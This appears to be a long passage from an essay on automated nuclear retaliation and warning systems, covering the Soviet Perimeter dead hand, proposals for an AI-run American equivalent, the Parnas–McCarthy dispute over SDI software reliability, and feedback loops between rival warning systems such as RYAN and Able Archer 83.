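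Soviet officials contradicted one another about launch on warning. Around 1969 Georgy Arbatov, who headed the Soviet institute for the study of the United States, told an American official that neither side would wait after a warning of attack and that each "would simply empty out its silos". Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet arms negotiator, raised the same possibility in April 1970. His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, asked whether governments should plan to fire on sensor readings that might be wrong. General Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present, told an American general that, as a military man, he should know the answer. In March 1983 the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, categorically denied that the Soviet Union was adopting launch on warning, though it had threatened to do so in response to the Pershing II.

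Intelligence reports suggested that Soviet forces were increasingly able to launch quickly, whatever Soviet policy was. President Carter was told that as much as 70% of the Soviet land-based missile force might be ready to launch in about three minutes. A later Pentagon publication stated that Soviet forces practised launching under tight time limits. This readiness does not show what Soviet leaders planned to do, and specialists still disagree. The National Security Archive cites Blair's view that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as sensors improved. It also cites an article by Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, whose title states that the Soviet Union had no such posture.

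In *Launch under Attack*, Steinbruner (1984) saw the pressure to adopt this policy as a symptom of growing instability in the nuclear balance. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had been working on a way to retaliate without having to launch on warning.

### Perimeter

The Soviet military tested a system called Perimeter in 1984 and put it on duty in early 1985. Its purpose was to get a launch order to the missile forces after an attack had killed the leadership or cut its communications.

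Perimeter would do this with command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders as they flew over the country. The United States had a similar device, the Emergency Rocket Communications System. Michael Boldrick, a retired Air Force colonel who had commanded a Minuteman crew, compared the two in *Dr. Strangelaunch*, written for Reason in the 1990s. As he understood it, the American rocket relayed a human order to crews, who still had to launch their missiles, while the Soviet rockets would send the order to more than 1,500 silos, bypassing the crews.

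Accounts differ on who or what would launch the command rockets. Boldrick believed that several would take off automatically after a prolonged break in communications between Moscow and the rocket forces. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet rocket forces colonel who had worked on Perimeter, described a longer sequence after the Cold War:

1. Senior leaders switched the system on in a crisis. In normal times it could not start a launch.
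2. Sensors looked for the effects of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, including ground shock, radiation and changes in air pressure.
3. If they found such effects, the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If the links were alive, the decision stayed with the General Staff.
4. If the links were dead, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who could launch the command rockets.

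On this account, machines established that the conditions for retaliation existed, and people took the last step. Soviet designers also considered a fully automatic version, but by most later accounts the leadership rejected it. Yarynich had worked on the system, while Boldrick wrote at a time when, as he acknowledged, Western governments had almost no first-hand knowledge of Russian launch controls. Yarynich's account therefore deserves more weight, though he had reason to present his own work as responsible.

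The difference may also be smaller than it looks. Officers in the bunker would know that nuclear weapons had exploded on their country and that their superiors were not answering. They would have been trained to launch in that situation. They could refuse, but they would have almost no way to learn anything that might justify refusing.

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made the world safer because it let leaders wait. Suppose a Soviet leader in 1985 was warned that missiles would land within 12 minutes. Without Perimeter, he had to fire on the warning or risk dying before he could retaliate. With it, he could switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, no missiles would be launched because there would be no explosions, but if it was true, the Soviet Union would still retaliate after his death. A false warning could set off Garwin's scheme, which acted before the first explosion,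 whereas Perimeter required both explosions and broken communications.

This is the best argument for a dead hand, but it assumes that the leader trusts the system to retaliate, that enough missiles will survive to receive the order, and that the sensors cannot mistake something else for an attack. A single accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion, followed by a failure of communications, might satisfy the system's conditions if it was already on. Because the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, the system could calm Soviet leaders but could not deter a first strike by American leaders who did not know it existed. No known crisis has tested whether it would make anyone wait before launching.

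Boldrick disliked the Soviet system and thought that people should keep command of retaliation even during a nuclear war. But he conceded the central point of the system's defenders, writing in Reason that because the United States had no such machine, Russia could destroy the links between leaders and crews and carry out "a nuclear Pearl Harbor unscathed".

### The proposal for an American dead hand

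In August 2019 two American nuclear strategists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States should have a dead hand of its own. They warned that hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, and cruise missiles that are hard to detect might leave a president too little time to learn of an attack, decide and send an order. They suggested a system based on artificial intelligence that would detect an attack, choose a response and direct the forces, using decisions that leaders had made in advance.

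Their system would work differently from the Soviet one they cited as a precedent. Perimeter was designed to respond only after explosions, which gave leaders more time. A system meant to respond faster would have to act on sensor data before the explosions, so it would face the same danger of false warning as Garwin's scheme, with even less chance for a person to notice the error.

Critics answered that the system would remove human judgement from the decision that most needed it. Jack Shanahan, the general who then headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said a few weeks later that he favoured using AI throughout the armed forces except in nuclear command and control. Schaefer reports that Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had made the same objection in 1969, when he rejected launch on warning because it required a "preprogrammed President".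 York accepted that the scheme was technically workable, but he feared how it would respond to a false alarm, or to a small or accidental Soviet attack that its designers had not planned for.

American policy moved away from the proposal. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop, meaning that the machine cannot act until a person has decided. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast with two former US officials, Chris McGuire recalls that when he suggested such a commitment in 2021, Pentagon staff wondered why anyone would use AI for the decision at all. He would still use AI widely in early warning and detection, but reserve the launch decision for the president.

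According to the introduction to ChinaTalk's discussion, Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not. Cold War evidence gives this view some support. The Soviet Union kept a larger share of its warheads on land than the United States did, and its command was highly centralised. In a 1979 assessment reprinted by FAS, the International Institute for Strategic Studies judged this centralisation to be perhaps the greatest weakness of the Soviet command system. Local commanders had little freedom to act without orders from Moscow, so a strike on the leadership could disable more of the force. But the same assessment found that Soviet leaders had better bunkers than their American counterparts, and so many communication links that isolating them with an American strike would have been difficult.

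The main argument that the United States can do without a dead hand is that an enemy cannot find its submarines. Garwin would have enabled his system only if that protection failed, and ChinaTalk's guests discuss the possibility that future AI could make submarines detectable. If it did, the demand for faster retaliation would return, along with the problem of trusting a single kind of warning.

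## The case against trusting strategic software

On 28 June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Pentagon on the software for Star Wars, and sent eight short essays with his resignation letter. Parnas (1985) argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that nobody could write trustworthy software for the programme. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and objected only to this project.

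The software would have to recognise an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had worked. It would have about 30 minutes to deal with thousands of missiles, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys, according to *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 thesis by Adams, an Air Force captain. An early Pentagon study estimated that the program would need 10 million lines of code, and some later estimates exceeded 40 million. Parnas thought the program's size made the problem worse, but his main objections would also have applied to a much shorter program.

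### Why software differs from other engineering

Parnas explained that traditional engineering relies on the mathematics of continuous behaviour, which rules out hidden surprises as long as every part stays within its normal range. For example, a small change in the load on a beam causes a small change in how it bends, so if the beam holds ten tonnes and also holds twenty, an engineer can be confident that it will hold fifteen. Software does not behave continuously. Changing one digit can send a program down a different path, so correct results for ten and twenty do not guarantee a correct result for fifteen.

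The alternative is to test every case, which works for a device with few possible states. A program that depends on 40 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A machine running a million tests a second would take about 13 days to test them all. With 60 conditions, it would take about 36,500 years. Computer chips have huge numbers of states too, but unlike software, they consist largely of many copies of a few small circuits, and engineers can test each kind of circuit completely.

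Parnas wrote that most programmers work by imagining what the computer will do first, then what it will do next. This becomes confusing once a program has to repeat steps, respond to events in an unpredictable order or share its work among several computers. Useful software exists anyway because programming is "a trial and error craft". Companies release a program once new errors turn up rarely enough to satisfy the managers, and users then find more errors.

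### Guesses about the enemy

A program that aims weapons has to contain assumptions about its targets, because programmers need them to decide how often to read the sensors, how to filter out noise and which patterns to recognise as a missile. In this case the facts about the targets were Soviet secrets, and the Soviet Union could change some of them on the day of battle, so Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors".

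The programmers also could not predict which satellites, computers and communication links an attack would destroy. Parnas had seen software keep working through equipment failures only where experience showed which failures to expect, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. Star Wars met none of these conditions, and an enemy would try to make many parts fail together.

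No one could test the system in realistic conditions, either. Military engineers test even small changes to an aircraft's software on the ground and then in flight, but errors still appear in battle, and programmers correct them on the spot. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. In a nuclear war lasting an hour or so, programmers would have no time to make such corrections.

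Parnas expected better methods to reduce errors but not eliminate them. In 1977 the managers of two Navy laboratories had asked him to rebuild a Navy program using the best academic techniques. The project was supposed to take two to four years but was still going on in 1985. One lesson was that the techniques work best for people who have built something similar before, and nobody had built anything like Star Wars. Parnas wrote that even with all the resources he wanted, "I could not do it", and that he did not expect another 20 years of research to change this.

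Some planners hoped that artificial intelligence would help. In 1985 this often meant expert systems, which programmers build from human specialists' rules of thumb. Parnas trusted such programs even less than ordinary ones. The specialists' rules turn out to be inconsistent and incomplete, and programmers add a new rule whenever they find a case the old ones do not cover, until nobody can predict what the program will do. Missile defence had no specialists to ask, because nobody knew how to reliably pick out warheads among objects coasting through space.

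Most AI systems now learn from examples instead of following handwritten rules, so part of this criticism is out of date. But these systems would need examples of decoys that an enemy might keep hidden until the attack, and their developers struggle to predict when the systems will fail.

### Errors in the specification

Software engineers call the statement of what a program should do its specification. Borning considers errors in the specification "the most pernicious", because the people who write it have to foresee every circumstance in which the system might be used. His example is the Gemini V spacecraft, which landed 100 miles from its intended landing point because a programmer had ignored the Earth's motion around the sun. In 1979 five nuclear reactors had to shut down after engineers found a mistake in a program for predicting earthquake damage. The program added numbers with their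 plus and minus signs when it should have ignored the signs, so stresses of +3 and −3 would come to zero instead of six.

Engineers usually protect a system against broken parts by adding spares, but the spares make the system more complicated. The first space shuttle had four main computers running identical software and a fifth running a different program as a backup. Its launch was delayed because the computers were out of step with one another, a problem that a single computer could not have had. An earlier correction to a timing fault had left a 1 in 67 chance of this happening each time the crew switched the system on.

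The shuttle's fault came from a repair, as faults often do. Borning cites an estimate that 20% to 50% of corrections introduce a new error. At those rates, removing 100 errors would take 125 to 200 corrections, assuming the programmers found every new error they made.

Routine use exposes some mistakes in a warning system, such as a failure to account for the rising moon, which led to a false alarm in 1960. But routine use does not show how the system would perform in a severe crisis, and nobody would create a series of such crises to test it.

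Thompson, in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, illustrates the problem with a gas or electricity bill. Suppose a program subtracts the units a customer has paid for from the units used, and bills for the difference. A customer who has used nothing more receives a bill for £0.00. The arithmetic is right and the program has followed its rule exactly, but whoever wrote the rule never considered this case.

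A company can apologise for a program's mistake and change the rule. According to Thompson, programs become dependable through this cycle of use, failure and correction, which is not possible for launch on warning. A launch program would also have to interpret ambiguous sensor readings, whose meaning depends on what else is happening in the world. Simulated attacks would not solve the problem, because the people who write the simulation leave out the same possibilities as those who write the specification. Thompson therefore ruled out reliable automatic launch on warning: "Not now, not in five years, not ever."

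That conclusion is stronger than his argument supports. An incomplete specification makes mistakes possible, but it does not show how likely they are, or whether an officer with eight minutes to decide would do better.

### What a proof of correctness proves

Program verification was meant to avoid the need for testing by proving mathematically that any computer following a program will do what the specification requires. Parnas had never seen such a proof for a program of even 500 lines that did practical work of this kind. He also wrote that, without a trustworthy specification, he would not know what a proof of the Star Wars software meant.

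Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, explained that second point in a paper for a congress in Budapest that opened on the day Parnas resigned. Smith, who worked at Xerox and Stanford, imagines a program for splitting a number C into factors. Its specification reads:

Given C, find A and B such that A × B = C.

The programmer proves that the program meets this specification and then tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The proof is valid, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1. If the programmer adds that rule, the program can return −1 and −14 and still meet the specification.

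A proof of this kind shows that two descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He accepted that such proofs were useful, because writing one forces people to state their assumptions and often exposes mistakes. Researchers in the field have since replied that they never promised an absolute guarantee.

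Both descriptions also depend on a model, a simplified picture of the world that leaves most things out. Traffic lights, for example, may detect vehicles by their metal, which works for cars but often fails for bicycles. A proof shows that the program fits the model, and a simulation tests this, but neither can show that the model fits the world. Smith thought nobody had a theory of how to establish that. If engineers had proved the 1960 warning software correct, they would probably have used a model that also left out the moon.

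Smith applied the same reasoning to people, who also think with simplified models. He wrote that a person who had to decide within seconds whether to destroy Europe should worry us for much the same reasons as a machine would. He suggested that governments negotiate ways to slow their weapons down. Leveson later reached a similar view of proof. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

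### The defenders' case

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, drafted several replies in 1985. One of them, *Statement on SDI* (August 1985), denies that any principle of computer science rules out 10 million or 100 million lines of correct code. McCarthy cited AT&T's telephone switching program, which he put at close to 50 million lines, as a success. He suspected that his colleagues were exaggerating the relevance of their expertise because they opposed SDI on other grounds.

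A July draft, *Computing for SDI* (1985), gives more of the technical argument. McCarthy proposed simulations harsher than any real attack, along with proofs that a computer could check. He pointed out that the software in Soviet decoys and other countermeasures would also be hard to debug. He added that AT&T's program, which he put at about 10 million lines in this draft, had worked when the company switched it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end.

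Parnas thought that even if the programmers succeeded in writing a correct program of that size, nobody could know with any confidence that they had. His claim is compatible with McCarthy's correct point that no theorem forbids such a program.

The telephone example does not answer that claim, because telephone engineers could watch ordinary calls, learn from breakdowns and repair the program. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), a guide to teaching the dispute, compares missile defence with chess programs, telephone switching, the space shuttle, nuclear power stations and fighter jets. Only missile defence has every complication on its list, including an intelligent enemy who chooses when and how to attack. The telephone network was also less dependable than McCarthy supposed. In January 1990 AT&T's long-distance service broke down for about nine hours because of an error in a software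 update. As each switch recovered from a fault, its messages caused neighbouring switches to fail.

In December McCarthy wrote a further draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), arguing that space programmes had suffered far fewer failures from software than from hardware. He admitted that he was relying on impressions from newspapers and said that someone ought to do a survey.

The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) came from the panel that Parnas had left. The panel agreed with him more than the public quarrel suggested. It called battle management the most important problem of strategic defence, saw fairly inflexible limits to how complex and reliable software could become, and accepted that a full-scale test was impossible without a war. It also criticised contractors who treated software as an afterthought to the weapons. Yet it concluded that engineers could develop the necessary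 techniques within several years, provided the design of the whole system kept the software simple.

The group's solution was loose coordination, with small clusters of satellites acting largely on their own information. Earlier plans had relied heavily on central files that tracked every object in the sky. The group found that tight coordination, for example to stop two stations firing at the same target, sometimes improved performance by only about 20%. By giving up that gain, engineers could test the defence in parts and estimate how the whole would perform. Planners already estimate missile performance this way. If one type hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, they expect about 80% to do so in war, because one missile's malfunction does not usually cause another's.

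Borning replied that each station in a loosely coordinated defence would have to perform the functions of the whole system, so the problems of complexity and testing would remain. The stations would also affect one another. They would need to exchange data to pick out warheads, and one station's successful shot could create noise that confused another's sensors. If the stations ran the same software, a decoy that fooled one might also fool the rest, and the estimate based on separate tests would be far too high.

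Parnas debated two members of the panel, Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen, at MIT in 1985. When Cohen mentioned the space shuttle's software, Parnas answered that NASA could postpone a launch, while a president could not call Moscow to postpone a nuclear war. In Bowyer's summary, Parnas argued that nobody could test the system, and Seitz replied that engineers could build it. Bowyer judges that Seitz did not refute Parnas's technical argument.

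Congress asked its advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment whether anyone could meet SDI's software requirements. In 1988 the office found a significant probability that the software would cause a catastrophic failure. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* reports this finding and rejects it.

### Imperfect defences and imperfect triggers

Much of the disagreement was about how well the system had to work. Parnas took literally President Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Cohen, according to Adams, would have counted any progress towards a defence as a major achievement. The Eastport Study Group wanted a defence good enough that no Soviet planner could be reasonably sure of a successful attack. McCarthy wrote that "perfection is not required" for deterrence.

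Suppose that 10,000 warheads have to pass through three layers of defence, and that each layer stops 80% of those that reach it:

10,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 80

A defence like that would ruin almost any plan to disarm the United States by striking first, but it would still let through 80 warheads, enough to destroy many of the largest American cities. Cohen could therefore call it a success and Parnas a failure, even if they agreed on how well it performed. The calculation holds only if the three layers fail independently.

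Partial success is worth much less in a program that orders retaliation than in a defence. A defence that worked 99.99% of the time would be a great success. But suppose a program that orders retaliation wrongly launched in one case out of 10,000. If it judged the signals behind as many Missile Display Conferences every year as there were in 1979, when there were 1,600 or more, it would start a war by mistake about once every six years, which nobody could accept.

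The Eastport group did not propose such a trigger. It wrote that people must control the strategic forces, and that the new sensors could give them more time to decide. But a missile defence also needs a trigger. To hit missiles while their engines were burning, it would have had to act within about 90 seconds of a launch, which would have left almost no role for human judgement.

Borning accepts that activating the defence by mistake would be less serious than launching a missile. But some designs relied on nuclear explosions to power lasers, and others would have launched weapons from submarines in a way that might look like an attack. General Abrahamson, who directed the programme, suggested putting important parts under automatic control only during a crisis. Borning objected that a crisis is when a mistake would be most dangerous, as he also argued about launch on warning.

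### The record since the 1980s

The United States never deployed the space-based defence, but a smaller system soon met the problem that Parnas had described. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office, which investigated for Congress, traced the failure to the computer's clock. It counted tenths of a second, and its stored value for one tenth was too small by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second:

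3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

In that time a Scud travels more than half a kilometre, so the radar searched for the missile in the wrong place. The designers had expected crews to move the battery often and run it for only a few hours at a time. Israeli users had already noticed the drift, and the Army had written a correction, which reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Users in a longer war could still benefit from that correction, but in a nuclear war it would probably have come too late for everyone.

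Program verification, which researchers now usually call formal verification, has advanced well beyond what Parnas saw. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia described a computer-checked proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines for a program of about 8,700, and took roughly 20 person-years. At the same rate, a program of 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years. The work required may fall a great deal, because language models have begun to write proofs that computers can check.

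Smith's objection does not depend on the cost. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. The bugs came from false assumptions the proofs relied on, mostly about how the verified code connected with everything around it. Verification therefore suits small components with exact requirements, such as a rule that a message without a valid code must never reach a launcher, but nobody can define a real attack that exactly.

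American missile defence policy has relied on the idea that imperfect systems are still useful. Bowyer reports that in 2001 the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, was willing to deploy some defences before testing was complete, because he thought even one that did not work properly would make an enemy hesitate. The ground-based interceptors that followed have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests, even though the crews generally knew much about the target beforehand.

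In January 2025 President Trump revived the plan for interceptors in space. The programme, now called Golden Dome, is meant to counter ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, including those of Russia and China. In May 2025 Trump put its cost at $175 billion, said it would be ready in about three years, and predicted a success rate very close to 100%. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, raised the cost estimate to $185 billion in March 2026.

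Most public criticism has concerned physics and cost. An American Physical Society study group estimated in 2025 that a defence would need about 16,000 interceptors in orbit to counter ten North Korean solid-fuel missiles fired in quick succession. So many are needed because satellites keep moving and few are over the launch site at any moment. The Eastport Study Group had calculated that only about 2.5% of an orbiting force could fire at missiles launched from a single place. Guetlein said in July 2025 that the physics was proven, and that the open questions were whether industry could build enough interceptors and at what cost.

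Outsiders have had little chance to judge the software. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the Pentagon's independent testing office to about 45 people. CNN reported that he did so after the office decided to oversee Golden Dome's testing. In January 2026 congressional budget writers complained that the Pentagon had not given them enough information to assess the programme's spending.

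Some of the old difficulties have eased. Computers are much faster, operators routinely update satellite software, and the crews of shorter-range defences in Israel and Ukraine have been able to learn from one attack before the next. CNN reported that the Pentagon planned a first large test of Golden Dome for late 2028. Such a test could show whether the sensors, computers and interceptors work together against a few targets, but not how the software would handle hundreds of Russian warheads among decoys that American sensors had never seen.

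## The case that two sound systems can be unsafe together

Parnas and Borning doubted that anyone could write software fit to manage a nuclear war. Boris Raushenbakh, a Soviet professor of mechanics and control, argued that even if both superpowers had error-free programs and hardware that always failed safe, their computers could still start a war that neither government wanted. His chapter "Computer War" appeared in Gromyko and Hellman's *Breakthrough* (1988), a book that Soviet and Western scholars wrote together.

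Each side's computers need a model of the enemy's forces to tell an ordinary day from preparations for an attack. Neither side shows the other its designs, so both models are inexact and sometimes wrong. Better engineering cannot correct them, because the other side keeps the missing facts secret. Parnas had already complained that American programmers would have to guess about Soviet missiles and decoys. Raushenbakh added that Soviet programmers would be guessing about American forces at the same time, and that each side's forces would react to the other's reactions.

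His main example was space weapons that strike within a fraction of a second, but he thought launch on warning could also lead to a war run by computers.

### From one danger sign to six

No sensible designer would let a computer fire at the first suspicious reading. Raushenbakh therefore imagined a graduated system, whose response depends on how many danger signs its sensors pick up at once:

1. With one sign, it watches more closely, for example by switching on extra tracking equipment.
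2. With two, it begins the slow support work needed to make weapons ready.
3. With three, it goes to intermediate readiness.
4. With four, it goes to full readiness.
5. With five, it takes non-nuclear military action, such as destroying some enemy satellites.
6. With six, it starts a nuclear war.

The number six is only an example. If the signs disappear, the system steps back down. Suppose system A classifies a fault or a test in system B as preparation for an attack. A goes up a step or two, then returns to normal when the fault is fixed or the test ends. The episode ends harmlessly as long as B's sensors cannot detect what A is doing.

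Suppose a rare natural event in space gives A one danger sign, and A switches on its extra tracking equipment. That activity counts as a danger sign in B's model of the enemy, so if B can detect it, B may take a precaution of its own. A then has two signs, the natural event and B's precaution, and starts to make its weapons ready. Control engineers call this positive feedback. It also makes a loudspeaker howl when a microphone picks up its sound and sends it back to be amplified again.

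Joining two stable systems often produces an unstable one, so engineers normally model and test the combination before anyone relies on it. They cannot do this when the two systems belong to enemies. According to Raushenbakh, such systems first run together when both are on duty, and their first test may be a military action.

One remedy would be to ignore small signs and respond only to an attack, but designers would then have to choose how many signs count as an attack. Suppose a known form of attack produces five signs and the sensors report four. The enemy may be hiding the fifth, the model may be wrong to expect a fifth, or there may be no attack. Programmers would have to decide years in advance whether four signs are enough to fire, and an enemy could confuse the count by launching decoys. Raushenbakh says that combining gradual and all-or-nothing responses would not remove the danger,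 though he gives no calculation to support this.

### The arithmetic of the loop

An illustration with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that A's precautions give B's sensors 0.8 danger signs for every sign that A registers, and that B's precautions give A 1.5 signs for every sign that B registers. A full round, from A to B and back, multiplies the signs by:

0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2

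If the original sign is brief, one sign becomes 1.2 after the first round and 1.44 after the second. After ten rounds it has become:

1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

That is enough to reach the top of Raushenbakh's scale, even though A always gives out less alarm than it takes in. If B's figure is 1.1 instead of 1.5, each round multiplies the signs by 0.88, and after ten rounds about 0.28 of a sign is left. Whether the alarm grows or dies away depends on the product of the two figures, and each side knows at most its own figure.

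An original sign that persists is more dangerous, because it is added in every round to the signs that come back. At 0.88 per round, the total would rise towards 1 ÷ (1 − 0.88), or about 8.3, and would pass six after nine rounds. A loop that an engineer would call stable could therefore still end in war. To keep the total below six, the product would have to stay below about 0.83, or somebody would have to find the cause of the first sign and remove that sign from the count.

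The length of each round also matters, because it determines how long the two governments have to talk to each other. Ten rounds take two and a half days if each lasts six hours, but only ten minutes if each lasts one minute.

Two booksellers on Amazon created a loop of this kind in 2011. One seller's software priced a biology book at 0.9983 times the rival's price, while the rival's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out both figures by tracking the prices daily. Each rule made commercial sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% a round, until the book cost more than $23 million. However, the sellers had little reason to watch the price of one old textbook, whereas crews watch nuclear forces all the time.

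### Bracken on tight coupling

The political scientist Paul Bracken had reached a similar conclusion by studying military organisations. He worried about tight coupling, meaning links so direct that a disturbance in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. A New York Review of Books review of his 1983 book on nuclear command quotes his judgement that the shift from loose to tight coupling was the greatest change in nuclear forces in 20 years.

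The units of a conventional army are loosely coupled, so a commander can sacrifice one to save the rest. Nuclear commanders cannot treat a small threat so calmly, because a single submarine might destroy much of the bomber force or kill the country's leaders. They therefore rely on immediate warning, central direction and prearranged reactions. Each superpower's sensors also watched the other's forces and could even monitor the other's warning systems. In his chapter for Gromyko and Hellman, Bracken wrote that American and Soviet forces had in certain respects become "a single gigantic nuclear system".

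Bracken accepted much of the official defence of that system. He thought the many added checks had made war from a single failure much less likely than 25 years earlier. He worried more about several errors happening at once during an alert, when commanders deliberately remove some checks so their forces can move faster.

One of his examples comes from the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. As Borning retells it from Bracken's book, American commanders had four alarming reports at about the same time:

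| Report | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Unidentified jets over Turkey | A flock of swans |
| 100 Soviet MiG-15 fighters over Syria | An official escort for the Syrian president |
| A British bomber shot down over Syria | A mechanical fault brought it down |
| A Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles | A scheduled exercise |

General Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to President Eisenhower, reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's operations plan, which then consisted of one massive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

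The four reports were unrelated, but during two international crises they looked like parts of a single Soviet move. A rule that counts danger signs would have counted four. The episode is weaker evidence for a feedback loop between the two sides, because all the misreadings were American and Borning's account mentions no Soviet reaction to anything the Americans did that night.

Bracken's other precedent is July 1914, when every army's mobilisation plan worked as intended. The New York Review describes how Russia considered mobilising against Austria alone, to avoid giving Germany a reason to join in. General Sergei Dobrorolski, who ran the mobilisation section of the general staff, objected that a partial call-up would spoil a full one later, and the tsar ordered full mobilisation. Russian planners had left themselves no workable intermediate step. But mobilisation took days, and governments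 were still exchanging messages during that time. Historians also disagree about how far German leaders chose the war rather than being dragged into it, and the timetables matter less as an explanation to the extent that they chose it.

### RYAN, a false model of the enemy

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, built a computer model of the enemy called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the program to 1979. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) summarises a secret 1990 report that discussed the model, written by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advised the White House. According to the report, the model used 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, including reports from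 agents abroad. It put Soviet power by 1984 at only 45% of American power.

Soviet leaders feared that the United States might use such a lead to attack without warning. Many senior commanders remembered the German invasion of 1941, and the accuracy of the new American missiles added to their worry. But the United States was not planning the surprise attack that the KGB was looking for.

Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* uses records from former Warsaw Pact countries to describe the signs RYAN was meant to cover. They included unusually full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives, museums closing to move their exhibits, and the mass slaughter of livestock. All of these could have innocent causes. A list like this raises B's figure in the illustration above, because more of the other side's ordinary activity counts as a danger sign.

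How much RYAN influenced Soviet leaders is disputed. The advisory board described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which anxious leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more anxious. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board's finding that the Soviets were "highly dependent on a computer model". Soviet alarm is supposed to have peaked in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. According to the board, Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would fire them, and grounded nearly all military aircraft except those gathering intelligence. The board concluded that Soviet military leaders may have been seriously worried that the exercise was cover for a real attack. War on the Rocks (2021) cites a commentator, Steve Blank, who blamed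 computer models for bringing the superpowers close to accidental war.

Miles argues that RYAN was still a research project at the time. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. The KGB did not settle the final list of 292 signs until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time", and a senior party official in Moscow pointed out that American computers often mistook geese or forest fires for Soviet attacks. Miles also finds that the direct link between RYAN and Able Archer rests mainly on the recollections of one defector, Oleg Gordievsky, who later said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the system seriously.

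Miles's evidence on RYAN's development is strong because it comes from officials who were working on it. His evidence on what frightened Soviet leaders is less complete because the KGB's archives have never been generally open. The advisory board had access to secret American intelligence but few Soviet documents. The two accounts may also describe different parts of the programme, since a database comparing the two countries' power could have been running while the list of warning signs was unfinished.

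The KGB built a computer model around an attack that nobody was planning. The evidence does not show that the model persuaded Soviet leaders in 1983 that an attack was coming, and Miles finds no sign that they considered striking first.

### What damps the loop

When a false alarm put American forces on alert in June 1980, Pentagon officials saw no rise in Soviet readiness. In the illustration, B's figure was close to zero that day, and the loop went no further. The alert lasted only minutes, so Soviet commanders may have had too little time to notice it or react. Asked about the danger of alerts reinforcing each other, an assistant defence secretary replied, "I'm going to duck that question", and at a later press conference officials could not rule it out in a future alert.

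Borning thought that in calm times the combined American and Soviet system had enough human checks to absorb one error, or perhaps a few. He compared these checks to hysteresis, the property that makes a thermostat ignore small changes in temperature. He expected the checks to weaken in a crisis, when officers would be less willing to dismiss a warning as a computer error.

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, may have broken the loop during Able Archer. He learned that some Soviet forces had gone to an unusual level of alert, and decided not to raise the alert of Western forces in return. Jones and colleagues suggest that this may have ended the war scare. The advisory board called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because Perroots acted on instinct and nobody had told him what the Soviet activity might mean. If Miles is right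 about how calm Moscow was, Perroots probably averted less than his admirers believe. Either way, a program that answered every alert with an alert would have raised the alert of Western forces.

A response can also calm the other side, which Raushenbakh's scheme does not allow for. Bracken recounts that in April 1978 two Soviet submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and eventually dispersed the aircraft, partly to show that it had noticed. Soviet sensors apparently detected this, and the submarines soon returned to their usual patrol areas. Deterrence depends on such reactions, but Bracken worried that in a crisis the dispersal might have looked like preparation for a bomber attack.

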